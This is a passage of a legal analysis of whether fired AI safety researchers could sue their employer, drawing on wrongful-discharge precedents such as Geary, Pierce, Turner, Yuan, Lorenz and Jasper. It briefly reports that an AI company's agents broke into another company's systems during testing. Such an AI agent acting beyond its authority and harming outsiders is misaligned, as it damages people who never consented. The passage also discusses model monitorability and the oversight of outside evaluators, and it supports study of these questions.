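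Unequal treatment is often the most persuasive evidence, but the employee needs a fair comparison. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the source of the three-step test, a company refused to rehire a Black mechanic after he took part in an illegal protest. The US Supreme Court said that evidence that white employees kept their jobs after equally serious acts would be especially relevant. A researcher accused of sharing a document would look for colleagues who shared similar documents and kept their jobs.

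A careless investigation can also suggest that the company did not care whether the accusation was true. The hospital interviewed Mendoza and his supervisor together, took no written statements and questioned no one else. It argued that firing both men proved its good faith, but Ikola answered that an employer might want to get rid of someone who complains, whether or not the complaint is accurate. By contrast, *Loggins v. Kaiser Permanente Int'l* (2007), a case note by the law firm Proskauer, describes an employer that won without a trial. The employer's investigators found an employee's private business files on her work computer and compared her business activities with her time records.

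An employer doesn't have to prove that its decision was wise or correct, as long as it genuinely acted for a lawful reason (Daily Journal, 2014). In *McGrory v. Applied Signal Technology* (2012), quoted by Shaw Law Group (2014), the court refused to infer discrimination merely because the employer lacked conclusive proof of misconduct. The court also said that an at-will employee has no general right to advance notice or a hearing. A researcher who never leaked anything could therefore still lose the case if the managers honestly believed the accusation and fired the researcher because of it.

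The employee must also connect the unlawful motive to the firing. An executive who has never heard of a report cannot fire someone for making it. But a hostile manager might pass a slanted accusation to an executive who is unaware of the dispute. California Courts' *Civil Jury Instructions (CACI 13–02)* include an instruction for this situation, which lawyers call the "cat's paw". If the manager's unlawful motive was a substantial reason for the firing, the executive's ignorance is not a defense for the company.

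### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. OpenAI had let METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the break-in.

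On October 9, OpenAI said of the three researchers it had fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

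In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 8 letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting improperly. The table lists the accusations and rumours they describe in the letter or in posts that NPR quotes.

| Subject | Accusation or rumour | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing | OpenAI was still developing its rules during an unprecedented investigation, and he made every effort to follow them |
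| Balesni's outside contacts | He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| An executive's email | Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing it | She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
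| A leak to The Information, a news outlet, about new model designs | A version of events in circulation | None of them was the source, and the article undermined their own work |
| A memo written for the board | A rumour that someone had shared it | Nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond |

OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders cannot check either account. As of early December 2026, there is no public report that any of the three has filed a legal claim.

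### A report or part of the job?

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues appeal to OpenAI's mission, its working norms and its public promise to give outside evaluators regular access, but they cite no law. Those appeals do not support a Tameny claim on their own. The researchers' lawyers could still name a law later, but they would need a report or refusal that the law protects, and the letter does not clearly describe one.

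It mostly describes collaboration. Korbak answered METR's questions as part of his job, in an investigation OpenAI had approved. The fact that this was part of his job would not defeat a claim in California, but giving an evaluator information about a known incident is not obviously a report that the company is breaking the law.

METR is also the wrong recipient for most purposes, because neither section 1102.5 nor section 1107.1, SB 53's whistleblower provision, lists nonprofit evaluators as recipients. Giving evaluators the same access as a company's staff would probably not make them its employees.

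Balesni's conversations inside OpenAI look more promising. He was working on commitments between companies to preserve monitorability, the ability of people to follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes out. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives. If he told a manager that a planned design would create a specific and substantial danger of losing control of a model, section 1107.1 might protect that warning. He was probably a covered employee, because he evaluated models for signs of misalignment. But the letter says only that monitorability is declining across the industry and doesn't describe such a warning.

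Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used the term. If OpenAI had fired her for supporting a political campaign, her lawyer might cite sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code, which bar employers from controlling employees' political activities. She has not said the petition was the reason, and OpenAI could point to the hundreds of employees who signed it.

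### Sharing or keeping confidential material

Courts do not give worried employees a general right to take or share secrets. Courts usually look at what the employee took, how they got it, who received it and whether the employee needed to share it.

In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter Co.* (1996), the Ninth Circuit ruled against an employee who had searched his supervisor's office after being denied a promotion. He went in after hours, copied sensitive papers about layoffs and showed them to a colleague. The court held that the age discrimination law did not protect this conduct, even though he was looking for evidence of discrimination. It weighed the law's purpose against the employer's interest in keeping its files private.

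The amount an employee copies also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied almost 11 gigabytes of company data. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether public policy can excuse a whistleblower from a confidentiality agreement, but held that it could not excuse copying so much without regard to what she needed. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017), an internal auditor took bank records and gave some to regulators. A federal judge in San Diego was more sympathetic and let him argue that public policy protected him from the bank's confidentiality claims.

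Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, and an unreleased model design could easily be a trade secret. A Tameny claim based on section 1102.5 would probably have the same exception, since the Judicial Council of California quotes a ruling that the tort "cannot be broader" than the statute it is based on.

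These rules fit AI safety work badly. A company that invites an outside group to examine its models needs employees to share sensitive material with that group, often quickly and before anyone has written detailed rules. If the company later decides that an employee shared too much, the employee can say that a manager approved it or that everyone did the same. Those facts may show that the firing was unfair and may help to show pretext, but they do not make the sharing a protected report.

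An employee who believes that a test result reveals a crime or a catastrophic danger is therefore safer telling a manager or the California Attorney General than telling an evaluator, even though the evaluator may understand the result much better than the manager does. SB 53 forbids developers to use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from making protected disclosures to the recipients it lists, which include managers and the Attorney General but not evaluators.

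An employee who keeps documents also risks recovering less. If the company learns during a lawsuit that the employee took files, it can argue that it would have fired the employee once it found out, though it cannot claim that the files were the reason for the original firing. In *Salas v. Sierra Chemical Co.* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that misconduct discovered after a firing can reduce what an employee recovers under the discrimination statute without ending the claim.

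### What each side would have to prove

If the researchers sued under California law, each would need a separate case, because OpenAI apparently gave them different reasons. Each would have to identify a protected report or refusal, its date, and the law behind it, and show that someone who influenced the firing knew about the report or refusal. Without a date, the timing of the firing would be weak evidence. Korbak could point out that OpenAI fired him soon after the Hugging Face investigation, but taking part in an investigation is not the same as reporting a violation.

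Suppose Korbak had told an executive in September that OpenAI was about to publish a false account of the break-in, though there is no evidence that he did. He would have reported possible deception. If he could also show that METR's questions had embarrassed the same executive, OpenAI's silence about the details of his alleged misconduct would look more suspicious. OpenAI would then need messages showing what he shared with METR and which written rule forbade it. Its defense would be weaker if it adopted the rule only after he had shared the information.

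If Balesni's managers saw and approved the material he sent outside the company, OpenAI would have to explain why it punished only him. If he left something out when he asked for approval, the company could say that it had a good reason to lose trust in him. Emails would probably settle what the managers knew better than either side's recollections.

Wang's case would depend on computer records. A request to the IT department, and a message to the executive minutes after she opened the email, would support her account. Access logs showing that she had opened many private messages would support OpenAI's. If the records matched her account, a jury might find it strange that OpenAI fired her over one mistaken click, but she would still have to connect the firing to something the law protects. The California Supreme Court requires evidence that the forbidden motive was a substantial factor in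 the decision to fire her, and an implausible excuse does not by itself show the real reason.

The researchers could argue that OpenAI's explanation has shifted. The company reportedly told Korbak only that the problem was his contact with METR, and later told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and in other ways. OpenAI would answer that every version concerned sensitive information, that its later statement covered three people, and that a short exit call need not cover every reason. The researchers' argument would be stronger if OpenAI later accused Korbak of something it had not investigated before firing him.

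They could also attack the investigation. If nobody asked Korbak about particular messages or let Balesni explain his approvals, a jury could compare OpenAI's investigation to the hospital's in Mendoza's case. OpenAI could cite *McGrory* and argue that it owed none of them a hearing. An employer may lawfully skip a hearing, but jurors may still find it less credible for doing so.

If a jury found that a protected report was a substantial reason for one of the firings, OpenAI could still try to prove it would have fired that person for the breach alone. Its best evidence would be earlier firings of employees who had committed similar breaches but raised no safety concerns. The researchers' best reply would be examples of staff who shared as much with METR, or misread an inbox in the same way, and kept their jobs.

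## Why have courts rejected safety objections based on professional judgment?

Safety researchers often object to a project because, in their professional judgment, it is dangerous, whether or not any law forbids it. Courts outside California have heard similar objections since the 1970s, from a steel salesman, a drug company's physician, a hospital therapist and a university researcher. All four lost, although no court found their technical judgment mistaken. The judges required a clear public policy and did not accept an employee's opinion, even an expert's, as a substitute.

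### The salesman and the steel tubing

George Geary had worked for U.S. Steel since 1953, selling tubing to the oil and gas industry. He came to believe that a new high-pressure casing was inadequately tested and could seriously hurt anyone who used it. His superiors told him to "follow directions". He agreed, but kept objecting and took the matter to a vice-president. By his account, the company then re-examined the casing and withdrew it from the market. In July 1967, the company fired him without notice.

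U.S. Steel denied that Geary's efforts had led to the casing's withdrawal, and offered to prove that it had sold the casing for years without incident. Because the company had filed a demurrer, the judges had to assume that Geary's account was true. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania still ruled against him by four votes to three in *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974).

The majority inferred that Geary had "made a nuisance of himself" by going over his superiors' heads, and that the company fired him to restore order. It thought a company could protect its normal procedures even from an employee with admirable motives. It also worried that fear of lawsuits would make employers hesitate to fire people who were bad at their jobs or could not work with colleagues.

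Geary argued that continuing to sell a defective product might have been a crime. The majority called this speculation, particularly since the company had apparently withdrawn the casing. His success inside the company therefore hurt his case. An AI researcher could have the same problem after persuading a company to postpone a dangerous release and then being fired for being difficult about it.

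In dissent, Justice Roberts pointed out that Pennsylvania's courts already made manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, and he thought preventing those injuries was plainly public policy. He added that employees have a duty to tell their employer what it needs to know, so U.S. Steel could have fired Geary for keeping quiet. The California Supreme Court later rejected a claim based on that duty in Daniel Foley's case. The argument about injuries is better, but it relies on judge-made law, which would not satisfy California's tethering requirement.

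The majority accepted that employers can easily abuse the power to fire when an employee must exercise "independent, expert judgment in matters of product safety". But Geary only sold the casing and claimed no technical qualifications. Someone who tests AI models for dangerous abilities fits that description much better, although the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania did not say that an employee who fits it would win.

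### Three engineers and the trains that drove themselves

Three engineers who did have technical expertise had already lost their jobs in California. Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder worked for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), which was building a commuter railway around San Francisco. Westinghouse had a $26 million contract for automatic train control. Hjortsvang, who had spent ten months with the Westinghouse team, began warning his superiors in writing in 1969. He predicted that in full operation the system would fail every three and a half hours on average, stopping a train each time. Blankenzee's memos brought only vague replies and warnings not to become a "troublemaker", according to Stephen Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. Bruder complained about how BART supervised equipment testing, and his managers did not act either.

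In late 1971 the three engineers went in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Helix told the press about the dispute, and in February 1972 the board voted by a large majority to support the managers. The managers then worked out where Helix had got his information. In early March BART told the engineers to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART fired them without written reasons. Gordon Friedlander reported that, according to Hjortsvang, the general manager had accused them of disloyalty.

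BART began carrying passengers that September. Three weeks later, a short circuit in a transistor corrupted a speed command. A train accelerated when it should have slowed and overran the station at Fremont, injuring a few people. Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* adds that a panel of distinguished engineers appointed by the state senate later confirmed that the train control was poorly engineered.

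The engineers sued BART for $885,000, alleging breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. In January 1975 a professional society, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), filed a brief that took no position on the facts. The IEEE argued that every engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten term that the engineer will protect public safety, so an employer breaks the contract by firing an engineer for genuinely trying to do so. If the court had accepted this argument, an engineer could have won without citing a statute.

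No court ruled on the argument. Soon after the IEEE filed its brief, BART offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000, and the engineers accepted because they were short of money and unsure of winning at trial. They had also falsely told BART's managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention, which Unger considers a weakness in their case. If a researcher at an AI company speaks privately to a board member, a manager may later ask whether they did, and lying would give the company a separate, lawful reason to fire them.

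In 1978 the IEEE set up a procedure for members whose careers suffered because they acted ethically. It seems to have helped few people. One member's account, ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, counts only three major cases in which the IEEE gave support before 2005, and in each the employer had already fired the engineer.

### The physician and the saccharin

Five years after the BART settlement, New Jersey's highest court considered whether a professional's ethics could protect her from being fired. Grace Pierce, a physician, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing liquid loperamide, a diarrhoea treatment for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained 44 times the concentration of saccharin allowed in a 12-ounce soft drink, and the sweetener's safety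 was then in dispute.

The whole team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But in late March everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the formula, apparently because the marketing division wanted them to. She objected in a memo in April. On May 9 she told her supervisor, Samuel Pasquale, that continuing the work would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it.

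Pasquale took Pierce off the project and asked her to choose others. At a meeting in June he criticised her competence and productivity, and she concluded that he was demoting her. She resigned the next day. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey assumed in her favour that Ortho had ended her employment because of the dispute over loperamide.

In Pierce's case, New Jersey's highest court recognised for the first time a wrongful discharge claim for employees dismissed contrary to a "clear mandate of public policy". It allowed them to sue in tort, in contract or both. But the court ruled, by six votes to one, that Pierce herself had no such claim.

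### When a professional code counts

The court said that public policy could come from legislation, administrative rules and decisions, and judicial decisions, and that a professional code of ethics may also express it "in certain instances". It reasoned that professionals must obey their profession's recognised code as well as the law, and that the code may require them to refuse an employer's order. California courts, by contrast, give weight to a professional code only if it has the force of law.

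The court limited this new source in several ways. A code that serves only the profession's interests, such as a rule against undercutting other members' fees, probably does not count. The code must also be the recognised one for the employee's profession, so an employee's private morals are not enough. The employee must also identify a specific expression of public policy.

Pierce lost on the last point. She relied on the Hippocratic oath's promise never to harm anyone. The majority thought those words were too general to prohibit research that involved no human subjects and could not lead to human trials without government permission.

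Justice Pashman agreed with the new rule but dissented because he thought Pierce should have a chance to use it. He listed codes more detailed than the oath, including the Declaration of Helsinki, the American Medical Association's research guidelines and the Nuremberg Code, under which an experiment's risk must never exceed its humanitarian importance. He also cited the New Jersey statute that lets the state revoke a doctor's licence for gross malpractice. Pierce had mentioned "ethical standards" in her complaint without naming these sources. Pashman found it unfair to reject her claim for that reason, because nobody knew she had to name them until the court announced the rule.

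That criticism seems right. But a second chance might not have saved her claim, because the codes Pashman quoted deal with experiments on people, and Ortho had not begun any.

AI researchers would have a harder time than Pierce with this rule. They need no licence, and a court might doubt that they belong to a "recognized profession". A researcher who is also an engineer could cite the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which Unger quotes in his account of the BART case. The code requires engineers to treat the public welfare as "paramount" and to tell the proper authority about conditions that endanger the public. It clearly serves the public, but the duty to put public welfare first is about as general as the promise to do no harm. The duty to notify an authority is more specific, and would better support an engineer who reported a danger than one who refused to continue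 a project.

### Why the prospect of later review counted against her

Pierce objected when Ortho was preparing an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application had to describe the drug's manufacture, its safety in animals and the planned human trials. The FDA then had 30 days to block those trials. The majority concluded that Pierce "could not have harmed anyone by continuing to work on loperamide".

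The majority denied that employees must wait until unethical conduct is about to happen. It reasoned that Pierce had never called preparing the application unethical in itself, or suggested that Ortho would test the drug on people without FDA permission. It wrote that the case would have been "far different" if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on human trials anyway.

The majority also saw no public policy against controversial research that might benefit patients, because legislators had created a system in which companies could develop doubtful drugs and the FDA would decide whether they could test them on people. It predicted "chaos" if a single doctor could decide by conscience whether a project should continue, because colleagues' consciences might differ.

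Pashman answered that Pierce wanted to stay out of the project without losing her career, not to stop it, and that Ortho had easily reassigned the work. He also doubted that the FDA could replace an honest physician inside the company, because the agency might never learn that a safer formula was three months away, and regulators had missed dangerous drugs before. He asked whether Pierce was supposed to wait until the first infant was in front of her, ready for a dose.

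He was right that the majority exaggerated Pierce's power. An employee who wins a wrongful discharge suit gets money, and the project goes on. The majority's worry makes more sense if many researchers object to the same project, because a company could then face a series of expensive suits over work that no law prohibits.

Pierce also made admissions that weakened her case. She testified that saccharin was controversial and that she did not know whether it was unsafe. Her lawyer told the court that she would not ask a jury to decide the question. She accepted that Pasquale was entitled to his own opinion. Many honest AI researchers would have to make similar admissions about the risk of human extinction.

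### Does the reasoning hold for AI?

A researcher who refuses to work on a more powerful AI model because they believe development should stop is in much the same position as Pierce. The company would certainly quote the passage about chaos, which fits this case. Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a company could not run a research programme if each of them had a legal right to settle the question.

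The majority's reasoning about the FDA is much harder to apply to AI. SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before they train, test or release a model, so if managers overrule a researcher, no public official has to examine the model before millions of people use it. The Supreme Court of New Jersey named three controls on drug research: the FDA, tort liability and corporate responsibility. Without an approving agency, only the last two apply to an AI developer. Tort liability normally comes after the harm, and a researcher who objects to a model usually already doubts that the company will act responsibly.

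The majority also assumed that work before human trials was harmless. That was reasonable for loperamide, since the drug could not harm anyone until someone took it. But AI agents can act on the outside world while a company is still testing them, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. Testing such agents is more like running a clinical trial than like Pierce's preparatory work, except that the outsiders at risk have not agreed to take part.

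So two of the reasons for ruling against Pierce are weak in an AI case. But an AI researcher would still have to identify a clear mandate of public policy, and the lack of a regulator does not provide one. A company could even use that lack to argue that a judge who protected the researcher's refusal would be creating a safeguard the legislature had left out. Congress requires approval before a company tries a new drug on people, so legislators know how to write such a rule, and they have not written one for AI models.

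That argument would probably succeed against a researcher who refuses to help train a larger model. It is much weaker against someone who refuses to run a test likely to break into other people's computers, because the hacking statutes already prohibit the break-in. New Jersey's rule might help an employee whose case falls between these two if a recognised engineering code had a precise requirement, such as a ban on connecting an experimental agent to the internet without a way to shut it down. A New Jersey judge could treat that requirement as a specific expression of public policy even if no statute repeated it.

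### "Patient safety" is too general

In Illinois, Mark Turner lost his case over a complaint about a single, well-defined hospital practice. He had worked as a respiratory therapist at Memorial Medical Center since 1983. In September 2006 the hospital was visited by the Joint Commission, a private body whose accreditation it needed to keep its federal Medicare and Medicaid funding. Turner told the commission's surveyor, in front of a hospital vice-president, that the commission's standard was to update a patient's electronic chart immediately after treatment, but Memorial let therapists do it at any time during their shift. He said Memorial's practice endangered patients. Memorial fired him six days later.

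In *Turner v. Memorial Medical Center* (2009), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously rejected Turner's argument that patient safety is public policy in Illinois and that firing someone for speaking in its favour violates that policy. The court said such a general policy would not tell employers what they may not do, and could eventually abolish at-will employment. Its examples of overly general policies included "product safety", from Geary's case, and the Hippocratic oath, from Pierce's. A lawyer who cites "AI safety" as the public policy in an Illinois court should expect the same answer.

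Turner had cited an Illinois statute that gives patients a right to care "consistent with sound nursing and medical practices". The Illinois Supreme Court found that, if the section covered records at all, it covered only their confidentiality. The court then mentioned a state health regulation that requires hospital records to be "accurate, timely and complete". This was closer to Turner's complaint than anything he had cited, because it covered the timing of records. He might still have lost, since a chart completed at the end of a shift is arguably timely.

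The judges did not decide whether a private accreditation standard can express public policy, because Turner had not cited a particular one. The trial judge had said it cannot, since the commission's standards are not Illinois law. This question matters to AI staff, who may want to rely on an outside evaluator's testing standards. Memorial's federal funding depended on its accreditation, so the commission's standards carried more legal weight than a voluntary AI testing standard does.

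Justice Appleton agreed in the appeal court that Turner must lose, but wrote that the limits on public policy were too restrictive to match what society expects. He thought it should be public policy for health professionals to speak truthfully to regulators about anything that affects patients. The Illinois Supreme Court replied that good hospital care is in the public interest, but that this does not protect every employee who reports something they consider bad for patients.

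In a later Illinois case, the Cook County health department told Dr. Lucas, an obstetrician and gynecologist, to complete training and treat male patients for sexually transmitted diseases, or face discipline and possibly dismissal. She answered that ten days of training would not qualify her to treat them, according to the opinion published by the Illinois Courts. She lost in 2013 because she had identified no recognised public policy. vLex's *Retaliatory Discharge Under Illinois Law* concludes that general references to health and safety "simply will not do" after Mark Turner's case.

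### When the law leaves the science to the employer

Daniel Yuan lost his case even though he could cite detailed federal regulations on the subject of his complaint. In 2001 he joined a yeast genetics laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. The laboratory received more than $11.8 million in federal money for one project over about nine years. In 2004 Yuan told colleagues that traces of DNA from earlier experiments were producing false results. In 2005 he wrote to Jef Boeke, the head of the laboratory, that most of the genetic interactions the project was finding were "bogus", and he continued to complain for years.

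According to Yuan, Boeke gradually shut him out of the project, although other researchers checked the data and agreed that the rate of false results was extraordinarily high. In 2009 Boeke said he would not renew Yuan's faculty contract unless Yuan found his own funding. Yuan took a part-time post for 2011 at $24,800, and the university let it expire when the year ended. In 2013 one journal corrected a paper by the laboratory, and *Nature* retracted another.

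Federal law requires institutions that receive federal research money to investigate misconduct and protect those who report it in good faith. The regulations define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude "honest error or differences of opinion". In *Yuan v. Johns Hopkins Univ.* (2017), the Maryland Court of Appeals held that these rules were not a clear enough public policy to support a wrongful discharge claim.

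The courts rejected Yuan's claim against Johns Hopkins for several reasons. The corrected and retracted papers showed that the researchers had been wrong, but not that they had falsified anything. Telling error from falsification requires scientific expertise, and the regulations give that task to the institution. Yuan had also complained mainly to people in the laboratory, including those he accused, although under Johns Hopkins's procedures he should have gone to the department's director or the dean. The university had let his contract expire, which was not a discharge. Retraction Watch's *Would-be Johns Hopkins whistleblower loses appeal in case involving Nature retraction* (2017) reported that the law firm Ropes & Gray called the outcome "significant".

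The problem with this reasoning is that the institution best placed to judge the complaint was also the defendant. Johns Hopkins's lawyer said in 2012 that the medical school was looking into Yuan's allegations about the *Nature* paper, but Yuan said nobody there ever asked him for more information. The judges were probably right that a jury would struggle with yeast genetics, but they could still have asked a jury the simpler question of why the university had let him go.

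The Maryland Court of Appeals relied on its own 2011 decision about Parks, who said the drug company Alpharma had fired her for reporting that it had broken an FDA rule on warning labels. The rule required a warning once there was reasonable evidence of a "clinically significant hazard", and the court would not decide for itself whether the company had met that standard. A binding safety rule may therefore not help a fired employee in Maryland if applying it takes scientific judgment. California was more willing to let federal regulations support a fired employee's claim in Richard Green's aircraft parts case.

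AI evaluators often make complaints like Yuan's. An evaluator might say that a colleague's tests badly underestimate what a model can do, or that the model had seen the test questions during training. If the colleague made an honest mistake, the company can call the complaint a scientific disagreement. An evaluator who finds that someone deleted the alarming results has a much stronger complaint, because a company that then publishes the remaining results may be deceiving the public. In Maryland, the evaluator would be wise to cite a law against that deception, since the court there rejected the research misconduct rules as a source of public policy.

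A company accused of breaching its SB 53 framework could use the Maryland judges' reasoning to argue that it is best placed to decide whether it has complied, because the framework is full of technical judgments. But California's Attorney General can enforce the framework, whereas the federal rules left Johns Hopkins to investigate itself.

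## Which safety objections have courts outside California accepted?

Other employees outside California have had more success than Geary, Pierce, Mark Turner and Yuan. In most of their cases, a statute or regulation already set how careful the employer had to be, so the judges did not have to choose between an employee's opinion and a manager's. These employees usually won only permission to continue the suit. Of the favourable decisions discussed here, only one, about a day-care centre in Iowa, followed a jury's verdict for the employee.

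### Mislabelled food and radioactive cobalt

Emard Sheets was quality control director, and later also operations manager, at Teddy's Frosted Foods. According to his complaint, he noticed that some vegetables were of poorer quality than the labels promised and some meat portions were underweight. In May 1977 he wrote to the company to recommend more selective purchasing. The company ignored him and fired him in November for unsatisfactory performance, after four years of periodic raises and bonuses.

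In *Sheets v. Teddy's Frosted Foods, Inc.* (1980), three of the five justices of the Connecticut Supreme Court let Sheets sue over his firing. They found the public policy in the state's Uniform Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act, which bans the sale of food with a false or misleading label. A seller could commit the offence without intending to deceive anyone, and Sheets's position might have exposed him to prosecution. The majority held that an employee should not have to choose between risking a criminal penalty and risking the job.

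The majority also distinguished Sheets from George Geary, the steel salesman, because Sheets's job included judging quality. That distinction would help an AI evaluator, but Grace Pierce lost in New Jersey's highest court despite her expertise. The Sheets majority had cited an earlier ruling in her favour before that loss, so the labelling statute is now the firmer basis for its decision.

Chief Justice Cotter argued in dissent that Sheets could have told the state's consumer commissioner, anonymously if he wished, without endangering his job. He thought the chance of prosecution "exceedingly remote" and doubted that firing someone who complained about Grade B vegetables did much harm to consumers. He described the stakes fairly, since the danger Sheets reported was far smaller than the one Pierce feared. But Sheets had a claim because the legislature had banned false labels.

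William Wheeler, a radiographer in the X-ray department of the tractor maker Caterpillar, objected to a danger to himself. He had worked for the company since 1955. Around the start of 1979, his supervisors told him he would have to operate a new unit containing cobalt-60, a radioactive metal. He repeatedly asked for a transfer, saying that the company operated the unit improperly, that he had too little training to handle cobalt-60 safely, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had found violations of federal regulations. By his account, Caterpillar refused the transfer and fired him for refusing to work with the unit.

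In *Wheeler v. Caterpillar Tractor Co* (1985), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Caterpillar's argument that the dispute was private because Wheeler had never complained to the authorities. It reasoned that Congress and the commission had already declared the public policy in the nuclear safety laws, and that the policy existed whether or not anyone reported a breach. The court also considered, on its own initiative, whether federal law displaced the claim, and decided that it did not. Justice Moran dissented because Congress had given nuclear whistleblowers their own remedy. Five years later, Vera English won on a similar preemption question in the U.S. Supreme Court.

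Wheeler, like Pierce, wanted to be excused from work he considered unsafe, but unlike her he could cite regulations that his employer was allegedly breaking at the time. The same court later found "patient safety" too general a policy in Turner's case, so an Illinois researcher who asks to leave an AI project would need to cite something closer to the regulations Wheeler relied on.

### The engineer who would not mislead NASA

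Paul Lorenz's case involved the work most like an AI evaluator's. He was a mechanical engineer who had spent 16 years at Boeing, specialising in how materials fracture. In 1972 he joined Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, and became principal investigator on several projects for NASA's space shuttle programme.

In the autumn of 1973 he first objected that the planned tests for the shuttle's external fuel tank were inadequate and that the designers did not have enough data to make the tank safe at the proposed price. The next year he told his supervisors that the right people at NASA were not receiving the data. When his supervisors did nothing, he told NASA's project manager, and the two organisations held a review meeting.

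Lorenz took the minutes, and a more senior official at Martin Marietta told him to change them. He refused, explaining in a memo that the changes would retract important statements the company had made to NASA. His supervisor warned him to "start playing ball with management". On another project, managers pressed him to attest that certain materials were adequate for the fuel tank of a proposed space vehicle. He refused because he thought the company had not tested them enough, and he told his superiors that signing would defraud NASA. In July 1975 the company laid him off, citing a lack of work, although he was extremely busy.

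The trial judge ended the case after Lorenz had presented his evidence, ruling that Colorado did not recognise the claim. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Martin Marietta Corp. v. Lorenz* (1992) recognised it and ordered a new trial. For claims like his, it required evidence that:

1. the employer directed the employee to do something illegal as part of the job;
2. the act would have violated a specific statute on public health, safety or welfare, or undermined another clearly expressed public policy;
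3. the employer fired the employee for refusing; and
4. the employer knew, or should have known, that the employee refused because of a reasonable belief that the act was illegal.

The court added the last requirement to separate conscientious employees from insubordinate ones, and to warn the employer before it decides to fire anyone. A researcher in Colorado who refuses an order without giving a reason could therefore lose an otherwise valid claim.

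Martin Marietta disputed only the source of the public policy, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a false statement to a federal agency or conceal a material fact from one by a trick or scheme. The company argued that this was a general ban on fraud, too broad to support a claim. The Colorado Supreme Court found the section specific enough because it expresses a clear policy in favour of truthful and accurate reports to the government.

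Lorenz's case differed from Geary's because he was ordered to mislead NASA. A jury could decide whether his managers wanted him to write something false without deciding whether the tank was safe. If he had complained only that the tank needed more tests, his case would have looked much like Geary's.

The court also applied its ruling to a firing that had happened 17 years earlier. It reasoned that an employer suffers no real injustice when it has to pay for firing someone who refused to break a criminal law. An AI company's employee who is fired before courts have settled which laws can support a claim could make the same argument, at least where the law is an old criminal statute.

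Colorado's courts still use the test. *Moreno v. Circle K Stores, Inc* (2026), a summary of a June decision in the magazine Colorado Lawyer, reports that the state's supreme court used it to recognise a claim for employees fired for acting in self-defence. The court drew the policy from a statute and the state constitution.

### An owner who wanted fewer staff

Kimberly Jasper became director of Kid University, a day-care centre in Johnston, Iowa, in August 2003. Mohsin Hussain, the president of the company that owned it, soon told her that the centre earned too little to justify its staff. She answered that cuts could break the state's staffing ratios, which required one staff member for every four children under two. They argued about this for weeks. In one meeting Hussain's wife, the company's vice-president, allegedly said that what the state's inspector did not know "won't hurt her".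 In late November Hussain proposed that Jasper and her assistant work in the classrooms so he could cut other staff, and she objected. He fired her on December 1.

A jury awarded her $26,915 for lost wages and $100,000 for emotional distress, along with some expenses, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. In *Jasper v. H. Nizam, Inc.* (2009), the Iowa Supreme Court restored the finding that the company was liable, but agreed that the award for distress was excessive. The court held for the first time that a regulation can express public policy in Iowa if it was authorised by a statute that furthers such a policy. In this case, the legislature had told the state's human services department to set the number of staff needed for children's "health, safety, and welfare". The Iowa judges cited Richard Green's case, in which California's courts had reached a similar result on the aviation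 rules.

Hussain never told Jasper outright to break the ratios. The court let the jury infer that he wanted her to, because he kept asking for cuts after she explained that staffing was already at the minimum. The centre also broke the ratios shortly after she left. This could help an AI employee whose manager never says to skip a required test but asks every week why it is taking so long. Jasper did not have to prove that the centre broke the rule while she worked there, or that she reported anything to the state, because her claim was that she had refused to break it.

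Under Iowa's version of the tort, an executive who takes part in the firing can be personally liable, whereas in California the employee can sue only the employer. But an Iowa employee must show that the protected conduct was the "determinative factor" in the decision, which is harder than showing that it was a substantial factor, as California requires.

### The guard who left his truck

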